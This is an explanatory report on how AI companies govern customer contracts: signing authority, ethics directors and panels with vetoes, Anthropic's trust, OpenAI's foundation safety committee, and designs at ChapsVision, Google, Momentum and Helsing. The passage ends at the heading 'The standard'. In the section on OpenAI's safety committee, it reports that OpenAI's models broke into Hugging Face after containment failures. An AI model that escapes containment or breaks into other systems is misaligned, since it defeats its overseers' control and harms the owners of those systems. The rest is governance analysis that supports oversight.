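# Independent ethics directors and board vetoes over customer contracts at AI companies

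## Who approves a customer contract, and what an ethics veto adds

An ethics director is a voting member of a company's board who is assigned to ethics or safety. An ethics panel reviews ethical questions from outside the board. Some panels only advise, while others hold a veto, which lets them block a decision on their own even if a majority supports it. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence have taken an interest in both ideas because their customers include police forces, armies and intelligence services. Public documents show no AI company with a director who has a written mandate to vote on individual customer contracts. The nearest known arrangement is at ChapsVision, a French software company whose ethics panel reportedly holds a veto over contracts. The effect of such a role would depend on how companies approve contracts without one.

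### From sales lead to renewal

In an invented example, a Delaware company with 300 employees sells software that links police records, phone data and number-plate readings and suggests whom investigators should look at next. One of its salesmen meets officials of a foreign police force at a trade fair. Three months later the force agrees in principle to pay $4 million a year for three years.

Up to this point the sales team has handled the deal alone. They know more than anyone else in the company about what the police want the system for, and they earn commission when the contract closes. The file then goes to the company's lawyers, who check export controls, sanctions lists, bribery risk and data protection to establish whether the sale is legal. They also assess what the company would owe if something went wrong. A lawyer may notice that this police force regularly arrests journalists,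 but if the sale is legal, the ordinary procedure doesn't require her to do anything about it.

A signing policy then determines who must sign the contract. ACC's *Contract Review and Approval and Signatory Authority Policy*, a sample document from an association of in-house lawyers, limits each person's authority by contract type, duration and amount. The *Contract approval and signatory authority policy* of W3C, a web-standards body, is simpler. The chief executive, chief financial officer or chief operating officer must approve the contract after the other two have been informed. A temporary delegate approved by all three may also do so. In the invented company, the chief executive may sign anything below $20 million, so she signs this contract. The board may read about it later in a quarterly summary.

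This is normal. In *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 case about directors' duty to supervise, a Delaware court observed that directors never consider most of the decisions a company makes, and that the law requires the board to authorise only the most significant ones, such as mergers, changes in capital structure and the appointment of the chief executive. Boards usually keep a written list of further decisions for themselves. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board*, a British guide to drawing up such a list, assumes that the board leaves day-to-day responsibility to executives. A list from IoD Ireland, the Irish institute of directors, includes transactions above a set sum and contracts outside the ordinary course of business. Neither test would send the police contract to the board, because it is worth $12 million against a threshold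 of $20 million, and the company ordinarily sells analysis software. Value thresholds track financial risk, so they can miss a low-value contract that is ethically worse than one the board reviews.

Three years later, an account manager renews the deal. By then the police have bought two extra modules on short order forms, one of them for face recognition. The system now does work that the original file doesn't describe, but nobody outside sales, legal and finance has had to look at the deal.

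An ethics veto would come between legal review and signature, and ideally again at renewal. It would depend on somebody referring the proposed contract to the ethics director or panel. Without a referral, a director cannot vote against a contract that the chief executive signs on her own authority, and in the invented company an ethics director would have had nothing to vote on.

### What the board decides, and for whom

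The board of directors holds final authority over a company's business. Many American companies are registered in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and it normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting. An independent director does not work for the company and has no other tie to it likely to bias their judgement. The board can hand nearly all of its authority to a committee of one or more directors, so a committee could approve or refuse customer contracts in the board's name.

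Boards have used committees to oversee contracts before. Caremark was a health-care company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients. To settle the shareholders' lawsuit, it agreed to set up a Compliance and Ethics Committee of four directors, two of them from outside management. The officers in charge of each business segment had to report to the committee twice a year, review existing contracts and get advance approval for any new contract form. Unlike an ethics veto over customers, this approval applied to the contract form, not the choice of customer, and the standard was legal compliance, which is narrower than ethics.

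Shareholders elect the board and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but not on sales to customers. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause.

Directors also cannot vote purely on conscience, because they owe a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who holds power for another's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, divides this duty into loyalty (acting in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for oneself) and care (informing oneself properly before deciding). If directors meet both and most of them have no conflicting interest, courts apply the business judgment rule and do not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. An ethics director who opposes the police contract in an ordinary company should therefore be able to connect the objection to the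 company's long-run interest, such as the risk of lawsuits, sanctions or losing other customers. This is usually possible, but it is harder when the sale is lawful, lucrative and likely to stay secret.

The objection has more room at a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with broader duties for its directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The people whom the foreign police will watch with the software plausibly count among those affected.

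MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation short of cash, accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that, when selling control, directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue only the highest price, as directors of an ordinary company must (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The shareholders had conceded that the directors were independent and had not challenged how they weighed the public benefit, so the ruling gives little indication of how a court would treat directors who weighed it badly.

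With this protection, a board that properly discussed the police contract would be hard to sue whether it refused or accepted the sale. The people under surveillance could not sue under the balancing rule, because only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) may do so. A public benefit corporation may therefore refuse a sale on ethical grounds, but any requirement to refuse has to come from a further rule about who decides.

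### Five degrees of power

Such rules differ mainly in what the company can still do after the ethics director or panel objects. The table shows how five of them would apply to the police contract.

| Power | What its holder can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tell management privately that the sale is wrong | Sign, and keep the objection private |
| A published finding | Tell the public the same thing | Sign, and answer for it in public |
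| One board vote | Vote against the sale at a board meeting | Sign, if a majority votes in favour |
| A binding veto | Stop the sale alone | Drop the sale, or change the rule that created the veto |
| Power to appoint or remove directors | Replace the people who supervise management | Sign, until the new directors intervene |

Publication harms the company only if outsiders care, and it has the most effect before signature, when the company can still withdraw easily. A director's vote matters when it changes the outcome, given how everyone else voted. On a board of seven with everyone voting, the ethics director's vote is decisive only if the other six split three to three. A single vote against is therefore much weaker than a veto, although press releases can make the two sound alike. The power to appoint directors, which a trust holds at the AI developer Anthropic, affects much more than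 any one contract, but it works slowly, and the police may have been using the software for a year before a new majority joins the board.

The ethics committee at Reality Defender, a New York company that sells deepfake detection software, is a recent example of an advisory committee. Reality Defender (2026) announced it on 5 May with three founding members: Keith Enright, a former chief privacy officer at Google; Luciano Floridi, who directs the Yale Digital Ethics Center; and Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety at Twitter. According to the announcement, the committee will advise the company and "inform decisions across product, policy, and partnerships". Floridi also called it an advisory role.

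The chief executive, Colman, described a stronger role for the committee in *Detection Has a Power Problem. Meet Reality Defender’s Ethics Committee*. He dismissed most ethics committees as "theater" and wrote that this one's job was to push back on what the company ships. One of the questions he listed for it was where to draw the line when a customer wants to use detection in a way the company thinks inappropriate, which comes close to contract review. But neither text gives the committee a vote, a veto, a right to publish or a right to see contracts before signature. Colman calls it "this board", yet its members are not directors, and a Reality Defender company page lists all three among its "strategic advisors". On paper, management can sign a contract over their objections, though they may still have real influence because a resignation would embarrass the company.

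### Contract, release and usage policy

A veto over customer contracts is also easy to confuse with two other controls that AI companies use, but a company can have either one without the veto.

The holder of a release veto can keep a new model off the market until it meets some safety standard, as the safety committee of OpenAI's board can. A decision to release the model covers every buyer. The hypothetical police force would be buying software that has been on sale for years, so a release veto could not block the deal, however dangerous the buyer. A contract veto can stop a sale to a bad customer, but it does nothing about a model that is unsafe whoever uses it.

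A usage policy is a set of contract terms that list what the customer may not do with the product, so it applies only once the sale goes ahead. In the police contract, it might forbid using the system against journalists. The value of that clause would depend on whether the police accept it, whether the company can detect a breach, and whether the company would cut off a customer worth $4 million a year.

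Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was about such terms. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the company was willing to adapt its usage policy for the military but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or the development of weapons that fire without human involvement. The military was already a customer, and Claude was then the only model it used for its most sensitive work. The restrictions still mattered after the contract was signed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that when the department defended in court its decision to bar Anthropic from its supply chain, its evidence included Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate the terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*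 (2026) reports that the appeals court sided with the department in September 2026 and that Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

Management normally negotiates usage terms, and it wants the sale. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, a news analysis of the same dispute, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, negotiated his company's own agreement with the department within hours of the standoff, later called the hasty contract a mistake, and then had some of the restrictions renegotiated. An ethics director with power over contracts could in principle insist on better terms as a condition of approval, which would link the two controls.

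### The case for the role and the case against it

The argument for an ethics veto begins with incentives, because managers are paid to sell, and the people who know most about a doubtful customer often have the most to gain from signing it. Boards do not always correct for this. Trooper Sanders, then a Rockefeller Foundation fellow, argued in VentureBeat that founders and investors dominate start-up boards, and that enthusiasm for the product and hope of a profitable exit can cloud their judgement. He wanted ethics experts on boards and, at the more powerful AI companies, a committee of independent directors that could seek outside advice and question senior managers without the chief executive present. He did not propose a veto. Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, advised boards in 2023 to understand how customers use AI, but this advice also did not include a power to refuse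 contracts.

Critics can object that a veto is power without accountability. Shareholders can vote out an ordinary director, but a veto they cannot undo lets a few people make decisions that harm others, including employees who may lose their jobs. Some customers object as well. Axios reported that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told Anthropic's chief executive that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. That complaint has some force when the buyer answers to voters, but much less for other customers.

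Delay is the more practical worry. A police tender has a closing date, and a company whose ethics panel meets quarterly can lose the contract because the panel didn't meet in time. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), which addresses companies that adopt AI more than those that sell it, counts moving too slowly among the biggest risks and warns against "impractical, resource-heavy governance". The length of the delay will depend largely on how many contracts the panel reviews. It is probably tolerable if the panel reviews only the few sales to police, military and intelligence customers, but reviewing every sale would give the sales team good reason to look for ways to avoid the process.

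## Appointment, removal, pay and access to information

An ethics director has to judge sales that most of her colleagues want to make. Her vote does little to check them if they chose her because they expected little resistance, can dismiss her when she objects, or control which documents she sees. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies outside management have power over who sits on the board, but neither company has published a rule that lets these bodies see or refuse an individual customer contract.

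### How a director loses her independence

Suppose a company that sells analysis software to police is appointing an ethics director, and its two founders hold 60% of the votes. They interview four candidates, prefer a law professor who seems constructive, and vote her onto the board. Nobody has behaved badly, but the founders have probably screened out the candidate most likely to oppose the police contract. Rules on tenure and pay can't correct this because they only take effect after the director is chosen.

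The founders could leave the nomination to a committee of independent directors, although the founders' votes elect those directors too. They could also set up an ethics panel and let it fill its own vacancies. The founders would then have no say after choosing the first members, but people tend to choose successors who resemble them, so if the first members are timid, later ones may be too.

The founders can ordinarily also use their majority to remove the professor without giving a reason, even in the week after she opposes the sale. A promise to remove her only for misconduct or neglect doesn't help much by itself, because a Delaware company can generally restrict removal in this way only if it staggers its board, electing part of it each year. Alternatively, the company can create a special class of shares that alone elects her seat, so that only the holder of those shares can remove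 her without cause. Either protection would also shield a careless or capricious director, which matters more if she holds a veto than if she has one vote among seven.

A short term has much the same effect as easy removal and is less embarrassing for the company. If the professor serves one year at a time, the founders can thank her and choose someone else without mentioning the police contract. A single long term, say five years without reappointment, removes both the fear of losing the seat and the hope of keeping it, but the company would be stuck with a bad choice for longer.

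Paying an ethics director in shares or options gives her a financial stake in the contracts she reviews. If she holds options on 0.2% of the company and investors value it at ten times its annual revenue, a contract worth $4 million a year adds about $40 million to the company's value and about $80,000 to the value of her options. A cash fee avoids this, but a generous one gives her a reason to stay on good terms with whoever renews it. Unpaid service favours people who are rich or who have little time for the work. A fixed fee for the whole term, payable even if the company dismisses her early, is probably the least bad arrangement.

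The director also needs research help. To judge the police contract, she would have to find out how that force treats journalists, what the software does with phone data and what the extra modules would add, which could take a researcher several days. A part-time director without staff will mostly rely on a summary from the sales team. A small budget that she can spend without the finance chief's approval would let her hire someone who knows the country.

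Even a well-staffed ethics director can only judge the documents she sees. If management chooses them, it can send her the original contract and leave out an order form that adds face recognition three years later. She needs a standing right to open any contract file, including renewals and amendments. Customers often insist on confidentiality clauses that limit who may read their contracts, so the company should name her as a permitted reader during negotiations, because adding her later would require the customer's consent.

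Intelligence and military contracts raise a harder problem, because the description of the work may be secret. American contractors with classified work follow a federal rule called the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. Under it, a person must have both a security clearance and a need to know the particular information. Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves and must be sponsored by a company or agency. Management would therefore start the ethics director's application and the government would decide it, although both want the contract to go ahead. A company can formally exclude an uncleared director from classified matters, but it must then affirm that she holds no position from which she could harm its performance of classified contracts. It could hardly affirm this of an ethics director who can veto those contracts.

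### Four appointers

Most of these weaknesses depend on who appoints the director. The table compares four arrangements and how far each reaches into customer contracts.

| Who appoints | Where it applies | How it can fail | Reach over a customer contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders or the existing board | Many start-ups, and three of Anthropic's seven directors | They choose people who agree with them | Only if the board takes up the contract |
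| A trust | Four of Anthropic's seven directors | Trustees may know too little about the business | Indirect, through the directors it elects |
| A nonprofit parent | OpenAI's commercial board | Nearly the same people sit on both boards | Indirect, unless the sale counts as a safety matter |
| An owner, subject to government approval | Foreign-owned US defence contractors | The government may also be the customer | Direct for proxy holders, who run the company |

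### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, combines the first two arrangements. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, while the founders control the election of the other three. The founders' power comes from one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust also holds a single Class T share, which carries no economic rights. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

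The trustees' own appointment is less independent of the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company chose the first trustees. Since then, serving trustees have chosen new ones, much as the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's choose their successors. Anthropic's trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

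Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability, because trustees are often re-evaluated by their peers. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, who sit on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, count it among the trust's weaknesses. The annual term is less dangerous here than it would be for the law professor, because fellow trustees, not the founders, decide on renewal. But a trustee who has made trouble for the company knows that her seat will be up for renewal within months and that her colleagues are in regular contact with its chief executive.

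The trust can influence a customer contract only indirectly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it acts by electing and removing directors and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. To stop a contract, the trustees would have to learn of it and then persuade or replace their four directors, who would have to put it on the board's agenda and vote together. Anthropic also lists giving advice among the trust's functions, but management can ignore that advice.

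The hardest step for an ethics director may be learning that a contract exists. Morley and colleagues report that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect confidential customer information. An ethics director would need that customer information. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain key board actions, but an ordinary sale that never goes to the board would not trigger it.

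Founders and managers keep some influence over the board as well. Because the trust controls a majority of its seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus, notes that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. A manager therefore helps propose directors who will supervise management, though the trust keeps the final say over its own four seats. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Neither has a published mandate to review customers.

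Directors may become harder to remove later. The Standard reports that the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed. An ethics director elected by ordinary shareholders could then normally be removed only for cause.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions before they agreed not to object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the foundation's board can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On paper, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, which controls four of seven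 seats.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by lawyers and former staff who opposed the change, points out that shareholders, as well as the foundation, can remove commercial directors. They need a two-thirds vote and can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Because the foundation holds about a quarter of the shares, nearly nine-tenths of the rest would have to vote for removal if it resisted. This protects directors from a single angry investor, but perhaps not from nearly all the investors acting together.

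Under the same memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power closest to a veto. It oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment" and has an effective approval right over the commercial company's actions in that area. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. In these matters, the committee and the commercial board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is a stricter requirement than an ordinary public benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests.

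The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested two delays to models and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, adds that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened. The requests suggest that the committee is more than a formality, but without knowing the reasons for them, it is hard to tell how much management had wanted to go ahead.

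Kolter sits only on the foundation's board. He may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety and security. This access works well for overseeing releases but poorly for customer contracts, because neither he nor the commercial directors will have a file on a contract that the chief executive signs without taking it to the board.

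In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a second person to this split role, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He is now a voting director of the foundation, a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that the foundation was not looking for a compliant overseer. Christiano also advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The foundation announced no matching rule that he stay out of OpenAI's decisions about sales to the government.

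Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the commercial board. Christiano's appointment brings the number to two. The California text refers to a "current" foundation director, which might mean someone already on the board in 2025, but both clauses are plainly meant to secure a second director who serves only the foundation.

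OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and the OpenAI Foundation continued it in July 2026 by adding David Vélez and Robin Vince to both. Not For Private Gain counted ten foundation directors at that point, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the commercial board. Christiano brings the total to eleven, and only Kolter and Christiano are not on both boards. If the foundation voted on whether to dismiss the commercial board over a sale, most of its directors would be voting on their own removal.

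Several of these directors also lead companies that buy from OpenAI. Vélez runs the bank Nubank, Vince runs BNY, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a customer. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Altman is the only manager on the board, so it can meet a narrow test of independence. Under the memorandum, the commercial board decides whether a director's outside ties compromise his judgement. That may be tolerable for model safety, but it would be awkward for contract review, where these directors might have to rule on their own companies' competitors or suppliers.

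Money and staff are weak points too. The commercial company must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs free of charge, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to oversight. The group also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worries that this financial interest could bias the committee towards speed.

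Whether any of these powers applies to a customer contract depends on what "safety and security" means. The memorandum lists decisions that need the foundation's written approval, such as selling the company or changing its mission, but does not list customer contracts. The committee's approval right might cover some sales. If an army wanted a special version of a model with certain safeguards removed, supplying it would arguably be a deployment, which the committee could stop. Selling an already released model to a police force that arrests journalists looks much more like ordinary business. OpenAI has not published the agreement that defines the right or the 2024 board resolution behind it. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the committee reviewed its Pentagon contract.

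### Directors whom a government must approve

American law has a stricter form of outside appointment for a different purpose. A US company under foreign ownership can do classified work only if it shields that work from its owner. The operating manual that governs clearances allows several ways to do this. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a representative on the board, but outside directors must outnumber the owner's people. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its voting rights to proxy holders, who run the business almost entirely without it. The owner keeps a say in only a few events, such as a merger, a sale of the company or a bankruptcy filing.

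Outside directors and proxy holders must be US citizens living in the country, must hold a security clearance, and normally must have had no earlier involvement with the company or its owner. The government must approve each of them. Under the government's standard agreements, the owner also generally needs government approval to remove an outside director, so it cannot freely replace one whose decisions it dislikes.

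Proxy holders can refuse a customer contract because they control the board. But their job is to protect classified information and national security, and a sale can be unethical without threatening either. The system is also a flawed model for ethics directors because the government that approves the proxy holders is often the customer. The Department of War would be unlikely to approve an ethics director who wanted to keep Anthropic's limits on military use.

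An AI company could adopt the same safeguards with a different approver. A charity regulator or a court could confirm that a candidate has no tie to the founders, and the company could be required to get the approver's consent before removing her. At OpenAI, the attorneys general receive notice of important governance changes and can enforce the agreement in court, but they do not approve individual directors.

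### Tests proposed from outside

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out a more general list of choices for ethics panels. It covers five questions: what the panel is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs. For each question, it compares options by how well the panel could reduce risks from AI, but it doesn't prescribe one design for every company. The list is useful because companies tend to announce the members first, as Reality Defender did, and leave the other questions open.

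Yoshino and Lemos (2026) make more prescriptive recommendations in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 and must follow its rulings on whether a particular post stays up. Drawing on that experience, Yoshino and Lemos argue that an AI company's overseers should have irrevocable funding, control over their own membership, and fixed, staggered terms with removal only for cause. They also argue that the overseers should publish their decisions with reasons, and that the company should have to respond publicly to non-binding advice.

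Anthropic's trust meets some of these tests. The trustees choose their successors, and by July 2026 their directors held a board majority. But Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust works in "near-total opacity", because its governing agreement is unpublished and few people understand shareholders' powers to override the trust. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel, who argued in Just Security that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. A contract veto would face the same difficulty if only management could apply the list of principles it used as its standard.

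OpenAI's safety committee has more binding power but publishes less about its work. The public learned of its two formal delay requests from courtroom testimony. Its resources are in principle well protected, because the commercial company cannot end the support agreement without the foundation's written consent.

The Oversight Board's record gives the proposal some support. Yoshino and Lemos report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That percentage is the board's own count, and Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the board. Their model would also need changes to cover customer contracts. The Oversight Board rules on posts that many people may already have seen, whereas an ethics panel would judge a confidential deal before it was signed. The panel could publish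 its reasons later without naming the customer, but readers would find those reasons harder to check. Yoshino and Lemos also want members from many countries, which would be nearly impossible for classified American contracts because foreign citizens ordinarily cannot get a US security clearance.

The White House has set a much lower standard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Under the clause on boards, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams that run its safety controls,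 receive reports from them and from internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

This could improve the flow of information, because auditors would report to directors as well as managers. But the clause does not define independence or specify who picks the committee's members, how long they serve or who can remove them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Anthropic could probably meet the requirement with its existing safety and risk committee. OpenAI would have to count a committee of its parent's board or form a new one.

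The committee deals with how models behave, and the controls it oversees concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company could comply fully with the accord and still sell surveillance software to any police force without the committee learning of the sale.

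## The written mandate: which contracts are reviewed and by what standard

The mandate of an ethics director or panel is the written statement of what they must review, by what standard and with what power. No AI company is known to have published one that lets a named ethics director vote on customer contracts, and searches found none at defence or surveillance companies. Some companies have described related arrangements, mostly in interviews and on web pages, and a former Google DeepMind researcher has drafted a full set of rules for an advisory panel.

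### Four designs

ChapsVision sells software that searches and connects large collections of data, and it presents its ArgonOS platform as a European alternative to Palantir, the American data-analysis company. It created its ethics panel in January 2023. ChapsVision's corporate responsibility report, *Rapport RSE 2023* (2024), lists five members, including Francis Delon, who chaired the French commission that oversees intelligence techniques, and Yann Padova, a former secretary general of the French data protection authority.

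In June 2026 ChapsVision's president, Silvano Sansoni, told Reuters that the company's ethics panel could block contracts, saying "They have a right of veto" (Marchandon, *ChapsVision says ethics panel can veto deals deemed risky*). The company's own documents describe a weaker body. Its web page *Independent Ethics Committee* says that the panel's members give opinions and that the founder, Olivier Dellenbach, may consult them. The staff conduct rules of November 2025, *Règles de conduite des affaires*, likewise refer to recommendations, and neither document mentions a veto. The panel may have gained a new power since then, or Sansoni may have been describing a promise to follow its advice, which management could break when a large customer is at stake.

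The researcher's draft, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), written with Google in mind, proposes a panel of seven senior staff to check government contracts against two standards and issue written findings. The panel could not block a contract. The chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead despite a finding of non-compliance, but a yearly report to all employees who work on the relevant AI would give the number of these overrides. The researcher believed Google had quietly weakened its 2018 AI principles, and wanted a panel that it could not weaken as quietly.

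The strongest power claimed is at Momentum, a company that helps charities raise money. Nyer (2023) wrote in *Structuring Corporations for Safety from Technology, and Ourselves* that Momentum's bylaws require its directors to send questions of AI safety to a separate board of trustees and adopt the trustees' decision unchanged. However, Nyer named no trustees and admitted that experts willing to donate their time were hard to find. It is unclear whether Momentum ever filled the seats or whether the rule is still in its bylaws.

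At Helsing, a German company that builds AI for armed forces, the founders decide which countries to work with. The company told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that it first checks an independent democracy index. If a country is not a clear-cut democracy, Helsing seeks independent advice and consults as many employees as possible before the founders decide.

| Design | What leads to a review | Standard | Who has the last word |
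|---|---|---|---|
| ChapsVision's panel | A country on a confidential list, or a risky use | OECD transparency indicators, the UN Charter and European rules | The panel, according to the president; company documents mention only advice |
| Proposal for Google | A government contract that may involve targeting or profiling | Two detailed standards on those uses | The chief scientist or chief executive |
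| Momentum's trustees | A question of AI safety | Long-term ethics, good governance and accountability | The trustees |
| Helsing's founders | A possible sale | Whether it helps to protect democracies | The founders |

### Why a perfect veto cannot repair weak referral

Suppose that the invented company with the police customer signs 200 contracts in a year, and that 8 of them breach its ethical standard. Its sales staff and lawyers refer 20 contracts to an ethics panel, including 6 of the 8. The panel rejects 5 of those 6 and wrongly clears the other. Three bad contracts go ahead, two because nobody referred them and one because the panel misjudged it. In general:

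**breaches stopped = breaches × share referred × share of those rejected**

Here that gives 8 × 6/8 × 5/6 = 5.

If the panel never made a mistake, the last share would rise to 1 and the company would stop 6 breaches. The other two would still go ahead because the panel never saw them, no matter how expert it was or how strong its veto. Suppose the sales team then learns to describe awkward deals more blandly, and only 3 of the 8 reach the panel. A perfect panel with an absolute veto would stop 3, fewer than the imperfect panel stopped before.

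The company might not notice the problem if it grades the panel only on the contracts the panel reviewed. The panel caught five of the six bad contracts it reviewed (83%), but the company as a whole stopped only five of eight (63%). Nobody referred the other two to the panel, so finding them requires an audit of unreferred contracts. A random check of 45 of the 180 unreferred contracts would include at least one of the two about 44% of the time.

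The company could instead refer all 200 contracts to the panel, but the panel would then block more sound ones. If it wrongly rejects 5% of sound contracts, the company would lose about ten good sales a year, compared with fewer than one when the panel reviews 20. A panel with ten times as many files would probably also read each of them less carefully.

When management can override the panel, the formula must also include the share of rejections that stand. If the chief executive overrode two of the five rejections, the company would stop only three of the eight bad contracts.

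### What sends a contract to the panel

The simplest trigger for review is a list of countries, because anyone can check where a customer is. ChapsVision's *Rapport RSE 2024* (2025) describes blacklisted, controlled and authorised groups of countries, which the company uses in TAMIS, its internal procedure for screening sales of regulated products and products in a legal grey area. The panel has helped revise these groups, partly to identify countries where the company might sell controlled products case by case, so its documented work has included finding sales the company could make as well as ones it should avoid.

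Sansoni told Reuters that the company also keeps a confidential list of countries whose contracts must go to the panel. Keeping the list secret avoids insulting the governments on it, but outsiders cannot tell how many countries are on it. Some contracts in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy democracies, can also go to the panel if the intended use seems risky.

A country list is a poor way to screen domestic customers. ChapsVision's staff rules define TAMIS as a procedure for export deals, but according to Marchandon, France's intelligence agency is the main user under the company's ArgonOS contract with the French government. Because France belongs to the OECD, a change in that work would probably reach the panel only if someone at ChapsVision judged the use risky enough to raise it.

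ChapsVision employees must themselves check whether a deal falls under TAMIS, and a salesperson on commission has a reason to decide that it doesn't. The company reduces this risk by forbidding staff to market any product its export control officer has not analysed. Since August 2024 it has also had a weekly export committee, which had met 39 times when ChapsVision published its report in July 2025.

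Even so, the panel depends on the employees it is supposed to check. On its website, ChapsVision lists among the panel's tasks giving opinions on a country, product or use when TAMIS "cannot yield a clear answer". Under this rule, the panel receives the cases that employees find difficult, but it will not receive the police contract if they wrongly consider it easy.

Under the proposal for Google, a panel member who works in AI research, rather than the sales team, would judge whether a government contract might involve one of the two standards. Contracts involving surveillance, predictive policing or biometric identification (such as face recognition) would require review before signature. The panel could read the full terms of every contract in its remit, any two members could reopen an active contract, and employees could report concerns anonymously. The panel would also audit a sample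 of the contracts that skipped the early review.

In theory this is the best of the four referral systems, because people who earn nothing from a sale run most of it. Its main weakness is that the company may not recognise some customers. A police force can buy AI through a reseller or an ordinary cloud account, and the proposal requires only "reasonable processes" for identifying such users.

Momentum's referral rule is much looser. The directors must refer "issues relating to AI safety", a phrase Nyer did not define. If Momentum sold a charity a tool for finding wealthy, lonely pensioners, its directors could treat the sale as a question of privacy or good taste and never refer it, and the trustees' binding power would not apply.

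Helsing screens the people and the business case behind each potential deal, so it may miss few doubtful sales. However, the screeners work for the founders, who want the company to grow.

### The standard

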